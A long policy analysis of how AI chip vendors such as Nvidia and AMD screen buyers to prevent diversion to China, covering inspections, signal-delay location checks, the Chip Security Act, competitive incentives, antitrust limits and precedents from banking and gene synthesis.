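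Of the 121 flagged buyers, 24 are diverters. A seller that refuses all of them turns away about four honest customers for each diverter it stops. This most affects small buyers that can't easily prove who they are.

Catching more diverters barely raises the share of flagged buyers who are diverters. If the check caught all 30 diverters instead of 24 but still flagged 97 honest buyers, fewer than a quarter of those flagged would be diverters. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the check still caught 24 diverters but wrongly flagged only 2% of honest buyers, or about 19, most of those flagged would be diverters.

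A flag therefore justifies investigating a buyer but is weak grounds for refusing the sale. If the seller puts the 121 flagged buyers through a second check that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 19 diverters and 10 honest buyers will fail it. Compared with refusing everyone flagged, this turns away far fewer honest buyers but lets five more diverters through. In practice, the two checks often make related mistakes. A forged contract that deceives the person reading the file may also deceive a site inspector carrying a copy.

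The proportion of buyers who divert chips is unknown, and it must be higher in some markets than in others. Nvidia reportedly left many companies in the Asian markets it reviewed off its approved-buyer list. Unless diversion was extremely common in those markets, most of these companies were not diverters, though Nvidia may have had other reasons to drop them.

The example also ignores the size of each buyer's order. The six diverters who pass might want 50 chips each, or one of them might spend $2.5 billion. A seller with limited staff should check its largest orders most carefully, even if large buyers are no more likely to be dishonest.

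### Inspections and usage data

Checks after delivery test whether the chips stay where the buyer said they would, which screening can only predict. The simplest check is a site inspection, in which inspectors compare serial numbers with the seller's records. A good inspection also confirms that the machines work, because labels are much easier to copy than working servers.

Inspectors can test a random sample of servers instead of all of them. If half of the servers at a site are replicas, testing ten at random will find at least one replica 99.9% of the time. In the Supermicro case, where prosecutors say there were thousands of replicas, a few tests should have been enough. Small thefts are harder to find. If only 5% of the servers are missing or fake, ten tests will detect the problem about 40% of the time, and inspectors need 59 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it.

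Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because otherwise a buyer has time to prepare. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the Supermicro indictment supports the point, since the defendants allegedly prepared the replicas before the Commerce Department's inspectors were due. Surprise visits are hard to arrange abroad, though. US officials generally need the host government's cooperation, whereas a company can write a right of entry into its sales contract.

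Data on a site's electricity use, heat output, software updates and repairs can show a problem between inspections. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a site with 1,000 of them should use around 10 megawatts when it is busy. If its electricity bill suggests 1 megawatt, most of the servers are idle or somewhere else. Servers also break down, so a customer that buys thousands of chips and never asks for a replacement part is unusual.

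Usage data is much more useful for spotting possible problems than for confirming them. A new data centre may run far below capacity for months while it looks for tenants, and some owners of AI chips keep their systems offline for security. The data can also come from the operator under suspicion, which may have tampered with it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The most discussed method of location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

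Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and about 200 km in optical fibre. Because the signal has to go out and back, the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = speed × delay ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, and is within about 1,000 km if the signal travelled by fibre. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

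A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, which can rule out distant places. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km, including Shenzhen, but it could also still be in Malaysia behind slow equipment. The delay therefore can't confirm that the chip has moved.

Precision depends on the network, because cables rarely follow a straight line and routers and firewalls add delays. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km of uncertainty if the signal travels by fibre. When several landmark servers surround a chip, each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. This is usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to exclude a move across the border,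 and ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A chip in China therefore can't appear to be near Singapore by sending its traffic through a computer there, because the signal still has to travel to China and back. To fake its location, someone would need to extract the chip's secret key or interfere with the software that protects it. People with enough time and physical access have broken the security of other chips, so a determined state could probably do the same here. But if each chip has a different key, breaking one does not give access to the next, and breaking 10,000 would be a large and expensive project.

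Disconnecting the chip is a much easier way to avoid the test. The vendor then knows that the chip has stopped responding, but not why. For example, it might have been moved to China, or its owner might have isolated it from the internet. Location verification therefore works best when the buyer has agreed to regular checks and, if a chip does not respond for a long time, the vendor sends an inspector or withholds the next order.

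### Nvidia's software and the industry's position

In written testimony on 3 December 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had developed and deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He gave no technical details. Reuters had reported a year earlier that Nvidia had built software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips, and that the software would estimate the chips' location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Fleet Intelligence is probably a version of that product.

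If installing the software is still optional, a smuggler will decline it. It could help an honest data centre notice a theft, but it would be much more useful against diversion if Nvidia made it a condition of sale, because a refusal would then be a warning sign before any chips had shipped. There is no published account of Nvidia imposing that condition.

Nvidia has been more positive about chip tracking in private than in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that company representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that they could build the tracking measures Congress was considering. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

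The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US chip trade group, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Its members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A trade group tends to defend its members' shared interests, so this statement is weak evidence of what AMD or Intel could do with their own chips. Nvidia's lead may also make a requirement easier for it to accept than for smaller competitors, which would have to develop the measures from scratch.

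### The Chip Security Act

The measures that Foster discussed with Nvidia are in the Chip Security Act, which would require every vendor to have some form of checking after delivery. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with strong support from both parties on 26 March 2026, a week after the first Supermicro charges. *Chip Security Act*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, records the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions a voice vote.

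Supporters of the Chip Security Act have since added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act and two other export control bills, which were not yet law but which Congress was on track to pass within days.

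The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March directed the Commerce Secretary to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show, as far as practicable, whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman explains that tracking by signal delay was only one of about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. This version was more flexible than the location-tracking law people often describe. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill, says it would require location verification and oblige chipmakers to report possible diversion.

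The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the bill, lists several ways to check on chips after delivery. These include periodic inspections or stocktaking at the buyer's approved site, and regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips. Certification would suit Amazon or Microsoft, but a Malaysian neocloud could not use it. The draft also allows checks through a landmark server and any other method the Secretary approves.

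Vendors could therefore face anything from a modest paperwork requirement to new software on every chip. If the department accepted inspections announced well in advance, the Act would add little to the kind of audit that Supermicro had already carried out. The March version gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that period and the president signs it in December 2026, the requirement could come as late as December 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after that, so it would not affect chips already in China.

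### Security, privacy and "kill switches"

Nvidia has argued that built-in controls would make its chips less secure. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely), because hackers and hostile states would try to take them over. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down, and Nvidia said it could not.

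Reber is right that a remote shutdown function would be dangerous, because anyone who gained control of a mechanism that could disable millions of chips could stop hospitals, banks and research centres at once. But a location check does not need one. The chip only has to sign a number and return it, and a vendor that suspects diversion can withhold future supplies. The Act's opponents have a better argument about future rules. According to the Washington Examiner, the Act would also have the Commerce Department study further methods of preventing diversion, and a foreign buyer has no guarantee that a later rule won't include remote shutdown.

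Any added software can also contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit. A small program that only answers location requests carries less risk than one that also reports temperature, workload and errors. Vendors could reduce the risk further by publishing the code for outside experts to examine.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US group that campaigns for the Act, says that location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is reasonable for signal timing alone, because a reading accurate to a few hundred kilometres gives the vendor less information than the delivery address it already has, and reveals nothing about the models or data on the chip. Usage data is more sensitive, because it can show when a company is training a large model and roughly how large the model is. A buyer in Brazil or India may reasonably want a contract that specifies what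 the vendor collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it passes any to the US government.

Opponents of tracking fear that it will drive foreign buyers to Chinese chips, while the Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips were. Buyers in Malaysia, for example, now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Reliable location checks would remove one reason for that restriction, but they would not settle the American concern about remote access.

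## Whether AMD, Google and other chip vendors will adopt the same checks

The Chip Security Act would apply to every vendor, but reports of approved-buyer lists, limits on Chinese tenants and demands for customer lists have so far named only Nvidia and firms that sell its chips. Nvidia's competitors must obey the same export law. Whether they go beyond it depends largely on how much business they would lose by refusing buyers.

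### What the other vendors do now

AMD is Nvidia's closest rival in selling AI chips to outside companies. It says it complies with US export controls, but no policy like Nvidia's is publicly known. AMD could have one without announcing it, since Nvidia's 51% rule became public only because people told a newspaper about it. AMD has also had less need for such a policy, because its main buyers have been companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which are easy to identify.

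Google has no comparable policy on record for TPU sales either. Its main task is to screen the customers who rent its chips. The few outside buyers reported so far, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are large American companies, and Google can settle terms with each by contract. Oracle is a harder case because it rents TPUs to its own customers, and it has reportedly agreed to rent advanced chips to Tencent. Google will have to decide whether to ask Oracle who those customers are.

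Broadcom makes custom chips for a few very large customers, which usually help design the chips and keep them for their own use. It knows these companies well, so it has little use for a list of approved customers. But if it ships finished TPU systems abroad, it is an exporter with the same legal duties as Nvidia.

Intel, Cerebras and Qualcomm sell far fewer AI chips, and none has published a policy like Nvidia's. Intel missed its target of $500 million in sales of its Gaudi AI chips in 2024. Cerebras earned 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year from G42, an Abu Dhabi group. Qualcomm's first announced customer for its newest data-centre chips was Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Exports of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed a licence since 2023, so US officials review such buyers whatever the vendor's policy.

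### The allegations against AMD

On 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect, the investigative outlet Hunterbrook Media published "AMD Has Its Own China Problem", a report on IEIT Systems, a server maker that is part of the Chinese group Inspur. BIS had put IEIT on the Entity List in March 2025. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026), Hunterbrook's main finding was that IEIT's server updates since the listing contained at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware, the latest posted on 19 October 2026.

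This firmware prepares the processor when a server starts. AMD does not publish it, and a server maker normally needs a business relationship with AMD to use it, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Stock Dives 15% Over Shortseller Report Alleging Export Control Violations*. IEIT, or someone close to it, therefore probably still had access to AMD's code. Hunterbrook did not establish who supplied the code or whether a licence covered the transfer, and acknowledged that it had not proved a violation.

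It also found nearly identical firmware at three companies that are not on the Entity List: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the match as 99.94%. Kaytus's audited accounts name IEIT as its ultimate holding company. IEIT's 2022 annual report listed Aivres as a subsidiary, but a later lawsuit over who owned Aivres was settled without a ruling. Hunterbrook found no company record linking Maginfra to IEIT.

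The firmware runs on a server's main processor, so its presence isn't evidence that IEIT received AMD's AI chips. Aivres is more relevant to that question because AMD lists it among the makers of servers that use its Instinct AI chips, and an Aivres manager told Hunterbrook that the company shipped to China and neighbouring countries. He declined to name destinations, and EconoTimes' summary doesn't say which products he meant.

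AMD rejected Hunterbrook's report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Hunterbrook had distorted how AMD does business and that AMD follows US export control law (정, 2026, *AMD, 中 수출 제재 위반 의혹에 주가 8% 급락*). Hunterbrook had a financial interest in the story because its affiliated fund had bet that AMD's share price would fall. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

US law currently treats IEIT's affiliates differently depending on the product. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that listed firms own by half or more, but it soon suspended that change. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, AMD can sell Kaytus ordinary server processors without a licence, unless it knows that they will go to IEIT or another restriction applies. For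 AI chips, the licence requirement based on the buyer's ultimate parent still applies. If Kaytus's accounts are right, an Instinct chip bound for Kaytus in Singapore would need a licence because the company's parent is in China. A seller that checks only for the buyer's name on the Entity List would miss this requirement.

AMD had faced another complaint two months earlier, over export-controlled radio chips, used in radar, that appeared to be on offer in China. AMD blamed diversion (Shilov, 2026, *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*). A Chinese seller had allegedly quoted $1,000 for a chip that normally costs $36,000, so the chips may have been salvaged or fake. They were not AI chips, but AMD gave much the same answer as Nvidia, that it had sold lawfully and someone further along the supply chain had broken the rules.

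### What a refused buyer costs

Suppose AMD and Nvidia compete for a group of doubtful neoclouds that would spend $1 billion on chips, $600 million of it profit for the vendors. If both sell, they split the profit equally. If only one screens, it turns all these buyers away and the other makes every sale. Screening costs a vendor $100 million for staff and inspections. These figures are invented, but they show how a vendor's profit from selling depends on whether the other screens.

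The table gives AMD's profit or loss in millions of dollars. The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| AMD's choice | If Nvidia sells | If Nvidia screens |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, with no penalty | 300 | 600 |
| Sell, with an expected penalty of $500 million | −200 | 100 |
| Sell, with an expected penalty of $800 million | −500 | −200 |
| Screen | −100 | −100 |

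Without a penalty, AMD earns more by selling without screening, whether or not Nvidia screens. The same is true for Nvidia, so neither company screens. If only Nvidia screened, it would lose $300 million in profit to AMD and also pay for the checks. The two companies also have no reason to agree on joint screening, since each would be $400 million worse off than if neither screened.

The result reverses if any vendor that sells to these buyers faces an expected penalty of $800 million. Screening is then the better choice for both AMD and Nvidia, whether or not the other screens.

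With an expected penalty of $500 million, AMD should screen if Nvidia sells to doubtful buyers, but it should sell to them if Nvidia screens, because the profit on the whole trade would then exceed the penalty. One vendor would probably screen while the other took all the doubtful buyers, so the trade would move to the laxer vendor without shrinking. For both to screen regardless of the other's choice, the expected penalty has to exceed $700 million, which is the profit on the whole trade plus the cost of screening.

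Expected fines alone may not reach $700 million. The maximum civil fine is usually twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion if AMD makes all the sales. AMD would need more than a 35% chance of paying that maximum for its expected penalty to exceed $700 million. Few sellers face a risk that high, so the threat of an export ban or criminal charges probably matters more.

#### Where the penalty does not apply

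BIS can punish only unlawful sales, and some of the buyers that Nvidia turns away are lawful. A small Japanese neocloud, for example, can fail Nvidia's 51% rule while staying under the legal threshold for remote access. AMD could sell it more chips without a licence, as long as the total for the neocloud's Chinese tenants stayed below that threshold. Sales to such a buyer fall in the top row of the table, where AMD always does better by selling.

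AMD therefore has good reason to match the checks the law requires, but much less reason to copy Nvidia's limit on Chinese business. Relative to its size, AMD also stands to gain more from buyers Nvidia refuses than Nvidia would lose. By Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025, AMD's shipments would have grown by about 13% if customers who took 1% of Nvidia's computing power had switched to AMD.

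AMD can't easily turn away lawful buyers, because it has been paying heavily to win customers and has committed itself to large purchases from suppliers. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could receive a discount in AMD shares worth up to 105% of the chips' price. *糟了！AMD的苏姿丰也“出事”了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article on Hunterbrook's findings, reports that AMD's purchase commitments rose from $12.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.8 billion in September, while it held $15.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

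#### When chips are scarce

If vendors can sell every chip they make, Nvidia loses no revenue by refusing a doubtful neocloud, because another customer will buy the chips at the same price. Screening then costs only the $100 million for the checks, so it is worthwhile if the expected penalty is larger than that. AMD can't sell to the refused buyer either if its own chips are sold out.

Nvidia may have been able to tighten its checks during 2026 partly because demand for its chips generally exceeded supply and AMD was in no position to take many of the buyers Nvidia dropped. In July, Shan and colleagues described "production ramp hell" for the MI455X, AMD's newest AI chip. If AMD solves those problems while Nvidia's recent surplus of B300s persists, refusing a buyer will cost both companies more.

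Buyers must also be able to switch vendors. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and a neocloud whose tenants want CUDA can't simply fill its racks with AMD chips. Shan and colleagues once saw no chance of AMD closing the gap with Nvidia in AI chips, but now see a meaningful chance. As AMD's software improves, Nvidia will find it harder to screen customers if its rivals don't.

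### What pushes vendors towards the same checks

A legal duty has the most direct effect because it removes the advantage of vendors with laxer checks. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, for example, BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Compute Law Blog. AMD's MI300X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just inside the TPP limit, and Nvidia's H100 also qualifies.

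Any vendor using this route to sell to China, including AMD, must meet the same requirements. The Federal Register (2026) requires the exporter to certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that production for China won't take foundry capacity from US users, and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chip's performance.

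A scandal can affect vendors that prosecutors haven't charged. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), and BIS issued the remote-access rule four days later. Dille (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Hunterbrook's report on AMD followed within the same week.

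AMD's shares fell almost 8% that day, cutting the company's market value by about $67 billion. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, also attributes the fall to a wider market reversal and to investors selling AMD to buy shares in Anthropic. Even if Hunterbrook's report caused only a tenth of the fall, it cost AMD's shareholders about $6.7 billion, more than 20 times what Seagate paid to settle its Huawei case. Short sellers now have a financial reason to look for weak screening at chip vendors, and they can profit without proving a violation.

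AMD is also unusually exposed to a change in US policy. It billed customers in China and Hong Kong for about $7.75 billion in fiscal 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue, against 9.1% for Nvidia. Much of this was probably for ordinary computer processors. PolicyRisk, which summarises company filings, notes that outside firms in China, Malaysia and Taiwan do nearly all of AMD's assembly and final testing. AI chips now need a licence for Malaysia, although BIS kept an exception for chips moving through manufacturing. AMD has a strong interest in keeping that exception, and a reputation for weak screening could make that harder.

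Server makers and distributors could spread the checks without any agreement between vendors. Dell and Supermicro sell servers with both Nvidia and AMD chips. Once their compliance staff have traced a neocloud's owners and confirmed its power supply for an Nvidia order, they would have little reason to ignore the results when the same neocloud orders AMD servers. They couldn't lawfully ignore a Chinese parent company. But a distributor that refuses to supply neoclouds with Chinese tenants only because Nvidia requires it can apply a looser policy to AMD's products.

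Buyers can reuse most of the paperwork too. An ownership chart, a power contract and a site description don't depend on the brand of chip, so a neocloud that has prepared them for Nvidia can send them to AMD with little extra work. That lets AMD ask for more documents without losing as many customers. AMD still has to reach its own conclusion about each buyer, because under the parent rule a seller can be liable even if the mistake was in someone else's check.

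Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the US government's validated end user programme offered a way round that problem, because US exporters could rely on its approval of a data centre. A private vendor's approval gives other sellers no such protection.

### What holds the checks back

Apart from lost sales, the main obstacle is confidentiality. Competitors could use a neocloud's customer list to decide whom to approach, and the capacity each customer has reserved can reveal an AI developer's plans. Neoclouds already have to trust Nvidia, which finances some of their competitors. AMD has similar conflicts of interest. 凤凰网 puts AMD's guarantees, leases and other customer-related financial commitments at more than $33 billion. If every vendor demanded a full customer list, a neocloud would have to give it to several companies that back its rivals.

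#### Antitrust limits on shared refusals

US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers, but it restricts agreements between competitors about whom to refuse. AMD could normally copy Nvidia's 51% rule lawfully if it did so on its own. But if the two companies agreed to apply the rule, or exchanged lists of neoclouds to turn away, a refused neocloud could sue them for a group boycott.

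In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said the boycott would have been unjustified even if copying designs were unlawful. By the same reasoning, a joint blacklist by chip vendors could be illegal even if it aimed to stop smuggling.

An industry body that issued approvals could also face an antitrust challenge. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had refused to approve its gas burner and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Courts have since become more tolerant of industry standards that are well justified and follow a fair procedure. A shared list of approved neoclouds would be safer if it had published criteria and a right of appeal, and if each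 vendor remained free to make its own decision.

The risk is much smaller where the law already forbids the sale. Sharing methods, such as how to recognise a forged power contract, is also safer than sharing names. Vendors can also lobby together for a rule that binds all of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association did something similar in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), which gave BIS joint comments on customer checks by chip manufacturers. Nvidia might welcome a law that made AMD's checks as strict as its own, since Nvidia has already paid for the inspectors.

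The government could also sponsor an agreement. The Defense Production Act allows officials to approve certain voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. No one appears to have publicly proposed using it for chip screening.

#### Chips below the legal threshold

Export law applies its strictest checks only to chips above certain performance thresholds. The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area. A vendor of weaker chips must still avoid selling to military users and companies on restricted lists, but it generally has no duty to trace the buyer's ultimate parent. It would gain little by adopting Nvidia's checks, and its customers might well object.

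Designing chips to stay below the limits is risky because BIS can change those limits. AMD made a weaker chip for China, and Fortune (2024) reported that US officials still required a licence for it. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for another of AMD's chips for China, the MI308, and AMD recorded about $800 million in charges, part of which it later reversed. A vendor that already knows its buyers can adapt to such a change faster, but few vendors would pay for full screening for that reason alone.

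### How foundries screen chip designers

Chip manufacturers already have something close to a common standard because BIS wrote one. In 2024, researchers found a chip made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese designer, Sophgo. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the foundry due diligence rule.

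The BIS due diligence measures apply to the companies that make chips and those that package them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that a front-end fabricator such as TSMC creates the circuits on a silicon wafer, while an outsourced assembly and test company packages and tests the chips afterwards. Neither can easily tell from a design alone what the finished chip will do, and a designer that works for Huawei has a strong incentive to lie about it.

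BIS dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless it can show otherwise. Under the original rule there were broadly three ways to do this:

1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, which includes large companies such as Nvidia and AMD.
2. The designer has "authorized" status, which depends mainly on being headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country. The manufacturer then has to check the designer and report to BIS.
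3. The manufacturer, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.) BIS allowed a higher limit in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that these checks add to a manufacturer's existing duties.

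Counting transistors helped small designers because it depended on the chip, not the designer's reputation. A startup in Singapore could design a modest chip for cars, have an approved company package it, and avoid needing a licence even if BIS had never heard of the startup.

The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster says the location of the designer's ultimate parent company can also count. Electronic Times' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a South Korean news report, says BIS has sharply cut back the fast route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It says the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies. The Singapore startup may now need a licence or BIS's approval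 before a foundry will ship its car chip.

Foundries don't check who eventually buys the chips. TSMC screens AMD as a designer, but this rule doesn't require it to investigate AMD's customers. Still, the rule shows how quickly a common check can spread when the government defines the test, keeps the list of approved companies and makes every manufacturer follow it. TSMC and Samsung can't compete by asking designers fewer questions. BIS says members of the public had asked for more procedures of this kind. Companies that fear liability may prefer a clear test, even a strict one, to deciding how much checking is enough.

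### Whether Chinese vendors could take the refused buyers

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would be outside any standard based on US export law. Their output is still too small to supply everyone that Nvidia and AMD turned away, so screening would do more than shift sales to China. If screening had stopped 5% of Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025, replacing them would have taken 148,000 H100 equivalents, more than Huawei shipped in that quarter, according to Voronoi's figures.

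Nearly all of Huawei's chips also go to Chinese customers, who can't buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they need. The exports on public record are tiny by comparison. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In May that year, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the statement within days. Even 10,000 exported chips would have been little more than 1% of Huawei's shipments in 2025. Exports may have grown since, but Huawei would have to divert chips from Chinese customers to supply foreign neoclouds on a large scale.

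A foreign buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips would also take a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licence. A neocloud that bought them after Nvidia turned it down might find it even harder to buy American chips later. Its tenants would have to adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

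Chinese customers of foreign neoclouds are more likely than the neoclouds themselves to turn to Huawei. A Beijing developer that loses access to Nvidia chips it rents in Malaysia can rent Huawei chips at home, where the US warning has less force and engineers have more experience with Huawei's chips. Fortune suggested in March 2024 that Huawei could eventually help fill the gap left by US controls, and Chinese vendors already hold a large share of their home market.

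## How customer checks became standard in banking and gene synthesis

Both banks and companies that make DNA to order had to start asking who their customers were, while some competitors did not ask. In banking, US law came first, and large banks later agreed among themselves on the details. In gene synthesis, companies started checking voluntarily, and governments are only now making the checks compulsory.

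### Banking

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. It dealt mostly with transactions. Money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) did not become a federal crime until 1986. Swiss banks went further in 1977, after a scandal at a Credit Suisse branch. They signed an agreement with their central bank to identify customers and the real owners of accounts, and accepted fines for breaking it.

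In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its 40 recommendations, published in 1990, governments should require banks to identify customers, keep records and deal with suspicious transactions. The recommendations bind banks only once a country writes them into law, because they are not a treaty. The European Community wrote them into a directive in 1991.

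The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published its first principles in 2000, after several of the world's best-known banks turned out to have held money for the Nigerian dictator Sani Abacha. Members agreed to find out who really owned a private client's account and where the wealth came from. The group later wrote a standard questionnaire for banks that hold accounts for other banks. A small bank can fill it in once and send it to many larger banks, which still make their own decisions. AI chip vendors don't yet have a comparable questionnaire.

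After the September 2001 attacks, Congress required every US bank to have a programme for identifying customers, and banks had to comply by October 2003. A federal rule requiring banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company customer took effect only in May 2018, 48 years after the Bank Secrecy Act. BIS moved much faster with chips, where its ultimate-parent requirement took effect 13 months after its first broad controls.

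The voluntary agreements produced workable methods, but they covered only the banks that signed and did not reliably change how those banks behaved. HSBC belonged to the Wolfsberg Group, yet in 2012 it agreed to pay $1.9 billion after US prosecutors found that Mexican drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it. The law covered every bank and added supervisors and penalties. It also gave US banks legal protection, which chip vendors lack, when they share suspicions about customers with each other.

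#### How the FATF puts pressure on countries

The FATF and its regional partner bodies cover more than 200 countries and territories. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries check a country's laws against the FATF's 40 recommendations, visit the country, and judge whether its system works in practice. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF puts it on its "grey list" with a published action plan, and removes it after confirming the changes on a further visit.

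The FATF can't fine anyone, so the pressure comes from foreign banks and investors, who become more cautious about a listed country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates, listed in March 2022, carried out its action plan and left the list in February 2024.

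This has worked well for getting laws passed. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but it found that the laws were much less effective in practice.

#### What the checks cost and catch

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company that sells compliance software, estimated in 2023 that financial crime compliance costs $206 billion a year worldwide. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but the cost would still be large if the true figure were half that.

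Authorities seize only a small share of criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities probably seized around 0.2% of illicit flows, or roughly $3 billion. Europol later estimated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. These estimates are rough, and they leave out crimes that people gave up on because moving the money was too hard. Still, it is difficult to argue from them that customer checks stop most laundering.

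Banks have strong reasons to show that they checked their customers. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than authorities could investigate individually.

#### De-risking

A bank can also protect itself by dropping a whole class of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money home. It won a temporary court order and later agreed to a transition period, but it still had to find another bank.

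De-risking affects small and foreign customers most because a bank spends nearly as much checking them as it does checking a large customer, but earns far less from them. Banks also stopped serving some other banks. According to a committee of central banks, the number of active correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks abroad, fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. That fall was partly due to low profits.

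The chip sellers that reportedly refuse any neocloud with Chinese tenants are doing much the same thing, and small chip buyers could lose access for the same reason Dahabshiil did.

### Gene synthesis

A gene synthesis company receives a DNA sequence from a customer, makes the physical DNA and ships it. Researchers use the DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus this way. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London.

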